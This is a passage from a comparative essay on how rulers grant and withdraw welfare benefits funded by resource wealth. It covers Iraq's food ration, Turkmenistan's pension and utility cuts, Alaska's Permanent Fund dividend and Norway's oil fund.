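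Blaydes, in *State of Repression*, draws on the same papers, which American forces and Iraqi exiles took from Baghdad after 2003. According to a review on the blog Musings on Iraq (2025), she argues that the regime punished individuals where it could identify its opponents, and whole communities where it could not. The history of the ration fits this pattern, although the review does not mention rations. The party knew who lived in each house in Baghdad and could threaten a single family, but it had lost that knowledge in the north, where it cut off the whole region.

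Researchers disagree about who made such decisions. Sassoon describes power as concentrated in Saddam's hands. Walter (2025) argues in *Contested City* that neighbourhood party officials often decided who received benefits or punishments. In 1988, for example, a poorly paid civil servant wrote to the country's highest council for help to build a house. The council passed his letter to the local party office, which checked his story and approved the money. If rations worked the same way, a family's risk of losing its ration card depended partly on which neighbourhood it lived in.

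Walter regards such letters as citizen advocacy. Kian, in *Cities, Power, and Everyday Order*, objects that people who appeal to a dictatorship's officials are asking for mercy and have no right to what they receive. Kian's description seems to fit someone like Mahmood better, since he could appeal only to the party he feared.

It remains uncertain how systematically officials withheld rations. Walter titles one chapter "The Weaponization of Food Rations" but warns that her conclusions are preliminary. Researchers can't search the text of her main source, a collection of 2.7 million pages. The party's memos also rarely mention violence, so its clerks may have left out other punishments. UN observers generally found that food reached households fairly in the centre and south, but a check on registered households would miss anyone officials had struck off the register. The evidence supports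 a deliberate policy of withholding rations from particular groups, within a system that fed nearly everyone else. Woertz (2019), in *Iraq under UN Embargo, 1990–2003*, likewise concludes from Iraqi archives that the regime used rationing to avert famine.

In October 2002, with another American war approaching, the Iraqi government began handing out double rations so that families could build up stocks. By January 2003, one recipient, Esther Yawo, had received her food for April and May. A family with several months of flour is harder to threaten, so the government was giving up some of its leverage, apparently because it feared panic more than disobedience.

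### The dispute over child deaths

In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, surveyed 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq and 14,000 in the north. Its director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. This figure came from comparing mortality with a projected trend rather than counting deaths. Because of it, many people believed for years that hunger and disease under the sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children. If so, the ration had failed badly, but MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) quoted a warning that Oil-for-Food was too recent for the survey to measure its effect.

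| Survey | Field staff | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| International Study Team, 1991 | International researchers | 43 before 1991, 128 in the first eight months of 1991 |
| FAO, Baghdad, 1995 | Iraqi government | 33 before the sanctions, about 245 after |
| Unicef, centre and south, 1999 | Iraqi government | 56 in 1984–89, 131 in 1994–99 |
| Three national surveys, 2004, 2006 and 2011 | UN agencies and partners, after Saddam's fall | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

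Dyson and Cetorelli conclude from the last row that the Iraqi government manipulated the 1999 survey to turn world opinion against the sanctions. They do not know how it did so. The government supplied the interviewers in the centre and south, so it could have interfered with the interviews or with the data afterwards. There had been similar doubts about the 1995 survey. When researchers went back to women who had reported child deaths in that survey, this time with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

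*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, from the Geneva campaign group GICJ, rejects their conclusion. The later surveys also have weaknesses. The organisers of the 2004 survey thought mothers were leaving out so many deaths that they interviewed every household again, and Volcker's inquiry largely dismissed the results. But if the true rate was 131, mothers in three separate surveys would have had to leave out more than two thirds of the deaths, and to forget deaths in the 1990s more often than those in the 1980s, although people usually remember recent events better. Large-scale manipulation is the more likely explanation for the figure of 131.

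If Dyson and Cetorelli are right, far fewer Iraqi children died under the sanctions than was widely believed, probably in part because of the ration. But the early ration was too small to prevent malnutrition, and in 2010–15 child mortality in Iraq was still about twice the level in neighbouring countries.

*The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) draws on Baath Party records to show how Iraq used its people's suffering for diplomatic advantage. Saddam's government fed Iraqis to prevent unrest at home and exaggerated how many had died to win sympathy abroad. Both helped the government survive, so its success with the ration is poor evidence that it cared about Iraqis.

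### Why elected governments kept the ration

Iraq's food ration continued after Oil-for-Food, the program that had paid for it, expired on 21 November 2003. The American-led occupation authority had still not published a full plan to replace the program. Officials considered paying people cash but kept the ration. The ration register had helped the dictatorship keep track of people, and Iraq's new electoral commission used it as the basis for the voter roll in the January 2005 election and to tell people where they could vote.

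Elected governments were worse at delivering the food. In 2005 some families received rice full of maggots, and newspapers reported metal filings in the flour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Shortages Gnaw at Iraqis' Stomachs, Morale*. Oxfam reported in July 2007 that only 60 per cent of people had access to rations. Violence had driven many families out of the districts where they were registered, and they struggled to transfer their ration cards.

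In late 2007 the trade ministry announced that it would cut the number of items in the ration from ten to five. IPS reported outrage at the plan in the town of Baquba, where one grocer said the ration had been the only help people got from the government. The ministry went ahead at the beginning of 2008. The ration was already unreliable, which may have made the cut easier to impose, since many families were losing items they had not been receiving.

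In November 2012 Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's cabinet decided to replace the food ration with 15,000 dinars (about $13) a person each month. Clerics and rival politicians objected that traders would raise their prices as soon as the free food stopped. If prices rose by a quarter, the payment would buy only 80 per cent of what it had bought before. With provincial elections due the following April, the cabinet backed down within days and let people keep the ration.

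Eibl and Hertog's argument that established programmes last has stronger support here than in Oman, where the ruler who introduced the benefits stayed in power for decades. Iraq's ration outlasted its founder, his party and the sanctions. It reached nearly every voter, and Iraqis could now vote or protest against a government that abolished it. Governments had oil revenue to pay for the food and no reliable way to identify the poor in order to feed only them. Thousands of agents, millers and importers also earned their living from the system.

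None of this protected the quality of the rations. Officials had less reason to fear the consequences of late or failed deliveries than they had under Saddam, because customers could not easily tell whether the agent, the importer or the minister was to blame.

### Fewer baskets for more people

On paper, the ration in 2026 is not much smaller than it was in 2003. In January the trade ministry said each person was entitled to nine kilograms of flour, three of rice, and one each of sugar and beans every month, along with oil and tomato paste, Kurdistan24 (2026) reports. In March the ministry denied raising the price above 1,000 dinars (about 65 cents) a person, according to Kurdistan24. The ministry had also threatened to prosecute people who spread rumours about the ration, which suggests the subject is still sensitive.

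Deliveries fall well short of a monthly ration. The government budgets for only ten distributions a year, and a former member of parliament told Shafaq News that two of last year's ten had not arrived (*Iraq loses $590M to fake food ration recipients*). The ministry insists that it delivered all ten, along with ten separate flour rations (Shafaq News, *Iraq assures stable food supplies, resumes crop imports*). This year it is clearly behind. On 3 October 2026 it launched what it called the fifth basket (Noon News Agency, 2026). If that means the fifth of the year, the seventh or eighth was due by then. The ministry has blamed the delays on contracting procedures and disruption to world supplies.

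Meanwhile the government has added people to the system. In June it began distributing a separate basket of sugar, oil, milk, tea and fine flour to about seven million people on welfare, according to Iraqyoon (2026). Al-Mustaqila (2026) reports that by late July it had restored the ordinary ration to more than a million families, after several years of excluding households above an income limit. It was also about to finish restoring the cards of families with a member in the security forces. The government evidently had these families in mind, as Dubai's ruler did when he spared such households a rise in electricity prices. It can present a restored card as a decision in people's favour, but it doesn't have to announce that a basket won't be delivered.

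The system also loses a lot of money. Officials say that in one year Iraq spent nearly $590 million on rations for more than three million ineligible people, including the dead and Iraqis living abroad. Their figure is plausible. Each distribution costs about $654 million, or $17 for each of the 38 million people whose records the ministry has updated, so ten distributions for three million people would cost a little over $500 million.

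Another member of parliament, Saud al-Saedi, estimates that the ministry loses $327 million a month by paying $9 for baskets that cost about $6. His figure is much harder to believe, because to lose that much at $3 a basket, the ministry would have to buy 109 million baskets a month, more than twice Iraq's population of roughly 46 million. Overpaying by $3 for 38 million baskets would cost $114 million a month, which would still give suppliers a strong incentive to defend the ration.

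Lee (2026) reports in *Iraq's Ration Card System to be Automated* that the trade minister met two technology companies in August to discuss automating the ration cards. Automation should make it harder to collect food in a dead person's name. It would also make it easier for officials in Baghdad to stop someone's ration without the cooperation of anyone who knows the family.

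## Turkmenistan: pensions and free utilities withdrawn by decree

No president of Turkmenistan has faced opposition like that of the clerics and rival politicians who saved Iraq's food ration in 2012. The Central Asian country became independent of the Soviet Union in 1991, with about four million people and some of the world's largest gas reserves. Its governments have since withdrawn hospital care, pensions and free utilities, sometimes while gas income was rising and sometimes after it had fallen. Turkmenistan therefore helps to separate what a ruler is willing to provide from what the state can afford.

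### Free gas and a president nobody could overrule

Saparmurat Niyazov, who had run the local Communist Party since 1985, became Turkmenistan's first president. In October 1992 he ordered free gas, electricity and water for the whole population, and in August 2003 the government added free table salt (*Starting from January 1, 2019, the population of the country is provided*, the text that later repealed both measures). The free utilities began in 1993. By 2017 each person was entitled to 35 kilowatt hours of electricity and 50 cubic metres of gas a month, and 250 litres of water a day (Rappler's *Turkmenistan ends free gas, power, water*).

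This was a cheap way to provide for people. At $100 per thousand cubic metres, the price Russia agreed to pay in 2006, one person's gas for a year would have sold for $60. The state probably gave up less than that, because its export pipelines could not have carried all the gas households used.

Niyazov's party was the only legal one. He also chaired the People's Council, the highest legislative body, and it made him president for life. The country had no independent trade unions or newspapers. Critics went to prison, and their relatives often lost their homes and jobs, according to Human Rights Watch's *Health and Human Rights Organizations Condemn Turkmenistan Plan to Close Hospitals* (2005). The state was by far the largest employer, so a family that lost a public job had few other ways to earn a living.

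Niyazov also controlled the gas money. Global Witness' *It's a gas* (2006) estimated that Turkmenistan earned more than $2 billion a year from gas. Its sources said that half went into a foreign exchange fund under Niyazov's personal control, a quarter into a second fund that he chaired, and the rest back into the industry. Almost none reached the state budget. The IMF found that the budget left out 75 to 80 per cent of central government operations. A ministry could therefore run out of money while the president had plenty, so an official claim of a budget shortage is weak evidence of what the country could afford.

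Much of the money in the foreign exchange fund went on construction in the capital, Ashgabat. Niyazov built palaces, marble apartment blocks and a 12-metre golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. Using press reports, Global Witness found that just two construction firms had announced projects worth more than $3.5 billion since independence. These were announced costs rather than audited spending, and the total for all firms was probably far higher.

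### Hospitals outside the capital

In January 2004 Niyazov ordered the dismissal of 15,000 health workers, about a third of the medical workforce, and replaced them with army conscripts. He also made patients pay for a wider range of treatments. Soon afterwards he announced a new $12 million health ministry building in the shape of a snake (Rechel and McKee, 2007, *The effects of dictatorship on health*).

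In February 2005 Niyazov ordered the closure of every hospital outside Ashgabat, although about nine in ten people lived elsewhere, in a country twice the size of Britain. His spokesman said that concentrating care in the capital would maintain its quality when good doctors were scarce (RFE/RL, 2005). The dismissals a year earlier can only have worsened the shortage. Niyazov asked why the country should "waste good medical specialists on the villages", according to IWPR's *Turkmenbashi Wields The Axe* (2005).

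The budget was short of cash. Niyazov had admitted on television in April 2004 that many public employees had not been paid for at least six months. But an unpublished IMF report quoted by Global Witness concluded that the country's high export revenue should have been enough to pay them in full.

Accounts differ on how many hospitals closed. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL later reported that Niyazov had shut all the regional ones. Rechel and McKee write that the government did not fully carry out the order after protests from abroad, and Global Witness heard in 2006 that provincial hospitals were still working. According to the research network PONARS Eurasia, Niyazov's successor promised to reopen provincial hospitals, so some had evidently closed. If foreign criticism did keep the others open, foreign critics had more influence over the government than Turkmen patients did.

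Nobody can reliably measure what the cuts did to people's health. The government had stopped reporting some health statistics to the World Health Organization in 2000. It recorded 14 infant deaths per thousand births, while Unicef's estimate for 2005 was 81.

### Pensions cut while gas income rose

In January 2006 officials summoned elderly people to district offices and told them that many would lose their pensions. IWPR's *Turkmen Pension Shock* (2006), which relies on anonymous interviews, reports that about 300 people at one meeting demanded to know the legal basis, and officials cited a verbal instruction. Niyazov signed a law on 25 January. Five days later the social security minister said on television that 100,000 people would lose their pensions and another 200,000 would receive less, according to CACI Analyst's *Reports Cite Anxiety Over Turkmen Pension Reductions* (2006). The state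 also stopped paying for sick leave and maternity leave.

People on the minimum pension of about $20 a month were to get nothing, as were former collective farm workers, who had been receiving less than $10. Higher pensions fell by about 30 per cent. Niyazov blamed the cuts on census errors about farm workers, while a ministry official said a review had found that pensions were inflated (*Turkmenistan despot axes pensions*). At the meetings, officials told people that their children had a duty to feed them.

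Gas income was rising at the time. In February Niyazov said that the export price had gone from $44 to $65 per thousand cubic metres and would probably reach $100 (RFE/RL, 2006). In September Russia's Gazprom agreed to buy 50 billion cubic metres a year from 2007 at $100 per thousand, according to RFE/RL's *Gazprom Says Price Agreed With Turkmenistan* (2006). Turkmenistan was also now paid only in cash, whereas Ukraine had paid for half its gas in goods under an earlier contract.

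The following comparison uses the market exchange rate and the figures from IWPR, CACI Analyst and Global Witness. It assumes that Turkmenistan sold the same amount of gas at both prices.

| Item | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Saved by ending 100,000 pensions of up to $20 a month | Up to $24 million |
| Saved by cutting 200,000 pensions of $40–50 a month by 30% | $29–36 million |
| Projects announced by two construction firms, average since 1991 | $233 million |
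| Extra gas income from the price rise to $65 | About $650 million |

The pension cuts therefore saved at most $60 million a year, less than a tenth of the extra gas income. At the official exchange rate the saving would be nearly five times larger, but still less than half of that income. Some local observers told IWPR that the government needed money immediately to build pipelines, which would earn revenue only later. But Niyazov could have postponed some of his building projects instead. He acted much like the well-policed ruler in the opening section's calculation, who cuts benefits although his treasury is full.

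Pensioners protested in two northern districts and in the port city of Turkmenbashi, according to rights groups cited in Wade German's *Turkmenistan* (2006). Russia's government also objected because the law affected thousands of retired Russian citizens (RFE/RL, 2006). Niyazov did not restore the pensions. The outcome supports Eibl and Hertog's view that short protests achieve little, but it counts against their argument that established programmes tend to last. The meetings called by officials had brought hundreds of people with the same grievance into one room, but no lasting movement followed.

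The free utilities may have made the cuts easier to impose. The foreign ministry answered criticism by pointing out that the population still received free gas, electricity, water and salt. Those benefits reached everyone, including the soldiers and city dwellers who could have caused the government more trouble than retired farm workers could.

### Pensions restored by a new president

Niyazov died in December 2006. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov, had been health minister during the dismissals and hospital closures. In March 2007 he signed a law that restored pensions to the people who had lost them and brought back maternity payments, as Associated Press' *New Turkmen President Restores Pensions to More Than 100,000* (2007) reports.

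Payments resumed only on 1 July, without compensation for the missing months, according to NBCentralAsia's *Pension Reform Falls Short of Expectations* (2007). Someone who had received $20 a month before the cuts had lost about $360 by then. The new basic pension of 300,000 manats was worth $58 at the official exchange rate but only about $12 at the market rate, so how generous it appears depends on which rate a report uses.

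Higher gas prices may have helped pay for restoring the pensions. But judging by the table, Niyazov could have afforded them too, so the change of ruler explains more than the change in revenue. Berdymukhamedov lacked his predecessor's personality cult, so he had reason to seek popularity, and restoring the pensions was an inexpensive way to gain it. As in Oman in 1970, people's welfare improved because one man replaced another. Unlike Qaboos, Berdymukhamedov faced no insurgency. He also kept the political system that had let Niyazov stop the pensions. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Reform in Turkmenistan* (2007) credited him with reversing some ruinous social policies but still ranked his government among the world's most repressive.

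### The end of free utilities

Berdymukhamedov withdrew the free utilities gradually. In September 2015 members of the Council of Elders, an advisory body loyal to him, suggested that people start paying market prices (Jamestown Foundation's *Turkmenistan Eliminates Generous Energy and Utilities Subsidies for Citizens*). The government had already begun to reduce the free amounts and charge for anything above them. In June 2017 the president called the subsidies "completely ineffective", according to The News' *Turkmen leader calls for end to free water, gas and power*, and that October he signed a law on charges. A September 2018 resolution ended the remaining free utilities, effective 1 January 2019.

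The state news agency's *Starting from January 1, 2019, the free provision of electricity, gas* (TDH, 2018) gives the official aims as developing a market economy and making better use of resources. The second aim was reasonable, since people tend to waste gas that costs them nothing. But the resolution offered households only "preferential prices", with no cash payment like the one Saudi Arabia had introduced a few months earlier.

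This time the country really had lost income. Energy prices had fallen, and Russia had stopped buying Turkmen gas for three years, according to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2019-20*. That left the government dependent on sales to China. RFE/RL called the downturn the worst economic crisis since independence.

Lower income explains why the government withdrew the benefits when it did, but it may still have been able to afford them. *Turkmenistan* (2021), a report on corruption there, cites information from international financial institutions that the country held about $35 billion in foreign reserves in 2015. The government publishes no reliable figures on its reserves, so outsiders cannot check how much was left by 2019. Ending free gas would also have done little to increase exports while Russia was not buying. The main benefit to the government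 was probably household payments into the budget.

Expensive building continued throughout. In 2016 Ashgabat opened a new airport with a falcon-shaped terminal, at a reported cost of $2.3 billion. In September 2017 it hosted the Asian Indoor and Martial Arts Games in a complex that reportedly cost about $5 billion. The president signed the law on utility charges the following month. As under Niyazov, most of the money from oil and gas bypassed the budget. The state agency that collected it had to pass only 20 per cent to the budget, according to the environmental group Crude Accountability.

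### Benefits and shortages in 2025–26

Almost everything known about recent cuts comes from Radio Azatlyk, the Turkmen service of RFE/RL, which operates from abroad and cannot name its sources inside the country. It reports that pensions arrived months late in the summer of 2025, without explanation. Meanwhile, state television showed elderly people at cash machines touching banknotes to their foreheads in gratitude.

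The government had raised wages, pensions and benefits by 10 per cent every year since 2021, but in January 2026 it gave no increase and made no announcement. Pension office staff told some people in person, and others found out when they checked their bank accounts, according to Radio Azatlyk's *Türkmenistanda aýlyklar, pensiýalar şu ýyl ýokarlandyrylmady, ilatyň aladasy artýar* (2026). Bank employees had to sign statements saying they had no complaint about their pay. The monthly child benefit stayed at 390 manats, enough for about one and a half boxes of baby formula.

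The minimum pension is slightly above 500 manats, or about $25 on the black market. That is little more than the $20 that IWPR reported in 2006, even before adjusting for dollar inflation. Many people get less than the minimum. AsiaNews' *Sotto i 100 euro al mese la pensione ad Ashgabat* describes a woman who received 372 manats in 2024 after 35 years of work, while retired police officers got between 800 and 1,400. AsiaNews took its account from Radio Azatlyk, so it is not independent confirmation. If it is accurate, Turkmenistan favours people connected with the security forces, as Dubai and Iraq do.

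The government has shown some signs of interest in improving benefits. In May 2026 it and Unicef completed a review that recommended wider child benefits and better management of the pension system, according to News Central Asia's *Turning Evidence into Action on Social Protection in Turkmenistan* (2026). The deputy labour minister called the findings an important basis for further work, a statement that did not commit the government to any payment.

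Energy that the state once gave away is now in short supply. Hundreds of people protested over power cuts, according to RFE/RL's *Rare Protest Hits Turkmenistan Amid Power Outages*. In August 2026, with fuel still scarce, the government cut the amount of diesel a vehicle could carry out of the country in its tank by half, to 150 litres (The Times of Central Asia, *Turkmenistan Tightens Diesel Limits as Fuel Shortages Persist*, 2026).

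Leaving the country is also difficult. Under Niyazov, people needed police permission even to visit two of the country's five provinces. In 2022 Turkey, a major destination for Turkmen workers, ended their visa-free entry at the Turkmen government's request. These restrictions make it harder for families to replace lost benefits with wages earned abroad.

In January 2026 rumours spread that the government would abolish pensions, as it had in 2006, though it had announced no such plan. One resident told Radio Azatlyk's *Sosial ulgamlarda pensiýa barada maglumat, il içinde 'pensiýalaryň ýatyrylmagy' barada gorky döreýär* that people had accepted the earlier cuts partly because they still had free utilities. Now that these were gone, the resident argued, people depended less on the state and might resist. The government has already taken away most benefits, so it does have less left to threaten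 people with. But it still employs most of those who have jobs, and the police who kept the pensioners' protests small in 2006 answer to a president whom no court or parliament can overrule.

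## Alaska and Norway: resource income under voters' control

In 2016, Governor Bill Walker of Alaska halved a yearly payment to every resident. His opponents had remedies that Turkmenistan's pensioners had lacked. Three quarters of the legislature could have overturned his decision, and a state senator and two former legislators sued the state, but neither remedy restored the money. Alaska and Norway have both kept large resource funds, unlike Nauru, which lost most of its savings. But Alaska's fund has grown while its payments to residents have shrunk.

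### The Permanent Fund and the dividend

Oil companies discovered the huge Prudhoe Bay field in northern Alaska in 1968. A single sale of drilling leases the next year raised $900 million, more than the state's entire budget. Kaznacheev (2026) writes in *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, a working paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government spent the money lavishly and within a few years was spending more per person than any other state.

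Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of the state's resource income for later generations and limit wasteful spending. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25 per cent of the state's mineral royalties and similar payments must go into it. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment. But the fund's income goes into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through the ordinary budget.

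In 1980 the legislature decided to use some of this income to pay Alaskans a dividend that rose with their years of residence. The US Supreme Court ruled that basing the amount on length of residence violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the first dividends, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone.

State law sets out how to calculate the dividend D:

D = 0.5 × 0.21 × (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅) ÷ N

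Alaska's dividend formula takes 21 per cent of the fund's total income over the last five financial years, slightly more than one average year's income, and divides half of that among the recipients. For 2023, the five-year total was $21.4 billion, which left about $2.25 billion to share among 624,354 people. That comes to $3,600 each, but the state paid $1,312.

### The 2016 veto and the court's ruling

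The fall in oil prices after 2014 left Alaska with a severe budget shortfall. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, following the usual formula. Governor Walker used his veto to cut this to about $696 million, and each recipient got $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that he later called this "by far" his most difficult decision as governor, but said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

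The three plaintiffs argued that Walker had nothing to veto. Under the 1976 amendment, the fund's income goes to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They read this clause as letting the legislature permanently reserve the income for dividends, so the money would move automatically each year.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The delegates who drafted Alaska's constitution in 1955–56 had banned the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose because they wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money each year. The amendment made an exception for money going into the fund. The judges found nothing in the amendment's wording, its history or the newspaper coverage before the vote to show that Alaskans had also meant to exempt money coming out. The dividend therefore needs a yearly appropriation, which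 a governor can veto like any other.

Legislators had apparently suspected this, because they had passed an appropriation for the dividend every year since 1982. Kaznacheev blames a 2018 rule on how much the state may draw from the fund for bringing political discretion into a system designed to exclude it, but Walker had already halved the payment in 2016. The dividend had felt like a right, much as cheap petrol did in the Gulf before 2015, because every government until then had followed the formula.

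The principal has been far more secure. In 2026 it was $59.4 billion, plus $14.4 billion in unrealised gains, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), the state body that manages the fund. The earnings reserve held another $18 billion, of which $4 billion was already committed to the next budget. The total is about $124,000 per resident.

Even so, the constitution protects only the principal's dollar amount. For the principal to keep up with inflation, the legislature has to approve regular transfers from the earnings reserve. It approved none for inflation in six of the eleven financial years from 2016 to 2026, but it twice moved an extra $4 billion into the principal without being required to, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's accounts. The fund's trustees want another constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts, because the state could run short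 of money if the earnings reserve ran out. Merging them might make the state's yearly income from the fund more reliable, but would not by itself determine how much of that income residents receive.

### What Alaskans received after 2015

Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, complains in *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week* that no official source regularly publishes the dividends the formula would have produced. The table compares the dividends paid, as listed in the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, with the best available figures for the formula dividends, rounded to the nearest $50.

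| Year | Paid | Formula | Share paid | Main reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | 100% | State followed the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,050 | 50% | Governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 | 47% | Legislature set its own amount |
| 2018 | $1,600 | $2,900 | 55% | New rule for drawing on the fund |
| 2019 | $1,606 | $3,000 | 54% | Legislature kept roughly the same amount |
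| 2020 | $992 | $3,000 | 33% | Pandemic and collapse in oil prices |
| 2021 | $1,114 | $3,950 | 28% | Formula amount rose with the stock market |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $4,250 | 77% | High oil prices in an election year |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,600 | 36% | Oil prices fell back |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $3,650 | 47% | Compromise in an election year |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,900 | 26% | Legislators avoided a deficit |
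| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650 | 33% | Legislators avoided a deficit |

The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include a supplement for energy costs. The formula figures for 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026 come, in order, from Alaska Public Media (2017), Keithley, NASBO (an association of state budget officers) and the Juneau Independent. Most of the others were calculated by applying the formula to the fund's published income, ignoring small deductions. The 2018 figure is less certain because the income for one of the five years is an estimate.

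Someone who qualified every year from 2016 to 2026 received about $15,900, roughly $20,000 less than the formula would have given them. The $20,000 difference overstates the loss, because paying the full amount would have meant higher taxes, fewer services or a smaller fund. The cut was still large, and the legislature made it while leaving the formula in law.

### Dividends against schools and taxes

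The formula depends on the fund's investment income, while the state's other main source of revenue is oil. In 2017 oil revenue was low, but the formula would have produced the largest dividend yet in dollars. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers now widely regard the formula as unaffordable.

Under the 2018 rule, the state transfers a fixed share of the fund's average value over five years to its general budget, and the legislature divides the money between dividends and everything else. This made the conflict between the two explicit. The transfer for the 2027 financial year was 5 per cent of $79.9 billion, or $4 billion of the state's $6.2 billion in general revenue, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026). Paying dividends under the formula would have taken $2.4 billion, almost as much of that revenue as the state's education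 and health departments receive together.

Governor Mike Dunleavy won office in 2018 after promising full dividends and was re-elected in 2022, but he has never persuaded the legislature to pay them. His proposal for 2026 would have used about half of the state's savings outside the Permanent Fund, as KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) notes. The House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend by 21 votes to 19. The Republican minority wanted to put extra oil revenue from the war with Iran towards a full dividend, while the majority preferred to spend it on public services, according to News From The States (2026). The Senate cut the dividend to $1,000, and negotiators added the $200 energy payment. Any budget that ran a deficit would have needed a three-quarters vote to draw on the reserves.

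Elections seem to have raised the payment, but only briefly. The Juneau Empire reported that since 2020 legislators had approved larger dividends in election years. The average was about $2,060 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, compared with $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. However, wars in Ukraine and Iran raised oil prices in two of those election years, so the state also had more to spend.

Alaska paid dividends below the formula amount for eleven consecutive years. This is hard to reconcile with the common saying, repeated by Kaznacheev, that the dividend is "the third rail of Alaskan politics", dangerous for politicians to touch. Voters may have protected a smaller benefit, since no legislature has abolished the dividend and it was between $992 and $1,200 in six of those years.

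One reason voters have not defended more may be that the alternative is a tax. Alaska has no personal income tax, so a legislator who promises a full dividend has to explain how the state will fund its schools. *Senate passes new PFD formula, hoping to break through gridlock* (The Alaska Current, 2023) reports that the state Senate passed a plan that year for a dividend of about $1,300, which could double if the legislature raised $1.3 billion in new revenue and rebuilt its savings. The plan did not replace the old formula.

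Keithley regards a dividend cut as a tax. Such a tax would be very regressive, since the $2,450 gap in 2026 is more than 12 per cent of a $20,000 income but little more than 1 per cent of a $200,000 income. High earners would generally lose more from an income tax than from a smaller dividend, so they have a reason to prefer the cut.

The money taken from dividends did not buy Alaskans better services either. Spending on state agencies fell by 16.6 per cent after inflation between the 2015 and 2026 financial years. Smaller dividends slowed that decline as oil revenue shrank.

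Research summarised by Kaznacheev found that the dividend had kept 15,000–25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line since 1990 and had not reduced overall employment, although part-time work rose slightly. Those estimates mostly cover years when the state followed the formula, so the effect on poverty is probably smaller now.

### Norway's fund and its taxpayers

Norway pays no dividend, and its people still pay high taxes. Long before anyone found oil, they had built the institutions that decide how to use those taxes. The constitution dates from 1814, governments have needed the support of parliament since 1884, and all women gained the vote in 1913. Unions and employers agreed on national rules for bargaining in 1935. In 1967 the country combined its pensions and disability benefits in a single national insurance scheme. Two years later drillers found Ekofisk, the first of its large oilfields.

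Norway's parliament created what is now the Government Pension Fund Global in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, which invests it abroad. Each year parliament transfers back enough to cover the gap between the government's spending and its other revenue. Under a guideline adopted in 2001, these transfers should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government originally estimated this return at 4 per cent of the fund's value a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. It can spend more in a crisis, as it did during the pandemic.

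The fund is worth roughly 20 trillion kroner, or about $2 trillion. Three per cent of that is 600 billion kroner, slightly more than 100,000 kroner ($10,000) for each of Norway's 5.6 million inhabitants. Norwegians receive this money as schools, hospitals and pensions, and it pays for about a quarter of government spending outside the oil sector.

Most of the remaining three quarters comes from taxes on the rest of the economy, including income tax and a 25 per cent value-added tax. The fund could not replace these taxes for long. If 3 per cent of the fund covers a quarter of the budget, the whole fund is worth slightly more than eight years of spending. With a 3 per cent real return and no new oil income, it could cover the entire budget for about ten years. Spending that much oil money at home would also push up wages and prices and make it harder for other Norwegian exporters to compete.

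These taxes leave Norwegians with much more leverage than citizens of the Gulf monarchies have. A government that let schools deteriorate or drove skilled workers abroad would weaken the economy that funds most of its budget. The government also needs parliament's approval for its taxes, and strong unions can interrupt work that the state depends on. Several Norwegian governments have ended strikes by offshore oil workers through compulsory arbitration, which suggests how costly those strikes can be and how far the state will go to limit them.

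That leverage could weaken as Norway's fund grows. The fund pays for a larger share of the budget than it did in the early 2000s. If it keeps growing faster than the economy, the 3 per cent guideline will let governments rely on it even more. In Alaska, where the state's own fund already supplies almost two thirds of general revenue, residents depend much more on their votes.

An ordinary majority in Norway's parliament could abandon the spending guideline, whereas Alaska's constitution bars the state from spending its fund's principal. Norway's fund has lasted because successive governments and the main opposition parties have accepted the limit, and because taxes let them pay for popular services without breaking it. A constitutional ban can protect savings without such agreement, but it cannot ensure that citizens receive any of the income.

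### Whether the order of events decides the outcome

The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) that timing explains much of the difference between Norway and countries such as Venezuela. Norway already had a capable civil service and a state funded by taxes when the oil money arrived. In Venezuela, oil companies began large-scale production under a dictatorship, while the modern state was still taking shape, and the country's politics developed around distributing the proceeds. The argument is plausible because Norway's taxpayers, unions and civil servants wanted to keep the institutions they had, which gave them reasons to resist anyone who tried to take control of the new income.

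Alaska gives this argument only partial support. Its constitution predated the Prudhoe Bay discovery and gave Alaskans a way to stop the legislature from spending the fund's principal. But the same institutions had let the government spend the $900 million it received in 1969, and the ban on reserving revenue, which also predated the discovery, later left the dividend unprotected.

Other old democracies saved much less than Norway. Britain spent its North Sea revenue without setting up a national fund. The Canadian province of Alberta created a savings fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska, but stopped making regular deposits in 1987. In both places governments remained answerable to voters, and no ruling family took the money. Institutions that predate a windfall seem better at stopping rulers from seizing the money than at making governments save it.

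Norway and Alaska also had other advantages. Norway was a prosperous country of about four million people when it found oil, and Alaska still has fewer than 750,000 residents. Alaska is part of a much larger democracy, whose courts can overrule the state and whose federal government pays for its defence. Alaskans who dislike what the state offers can move elsewhere in the United States without losing their citizenship. With so few cases, we cannot separate the effect of older institutions from the effects of wealth, size and outside protection.

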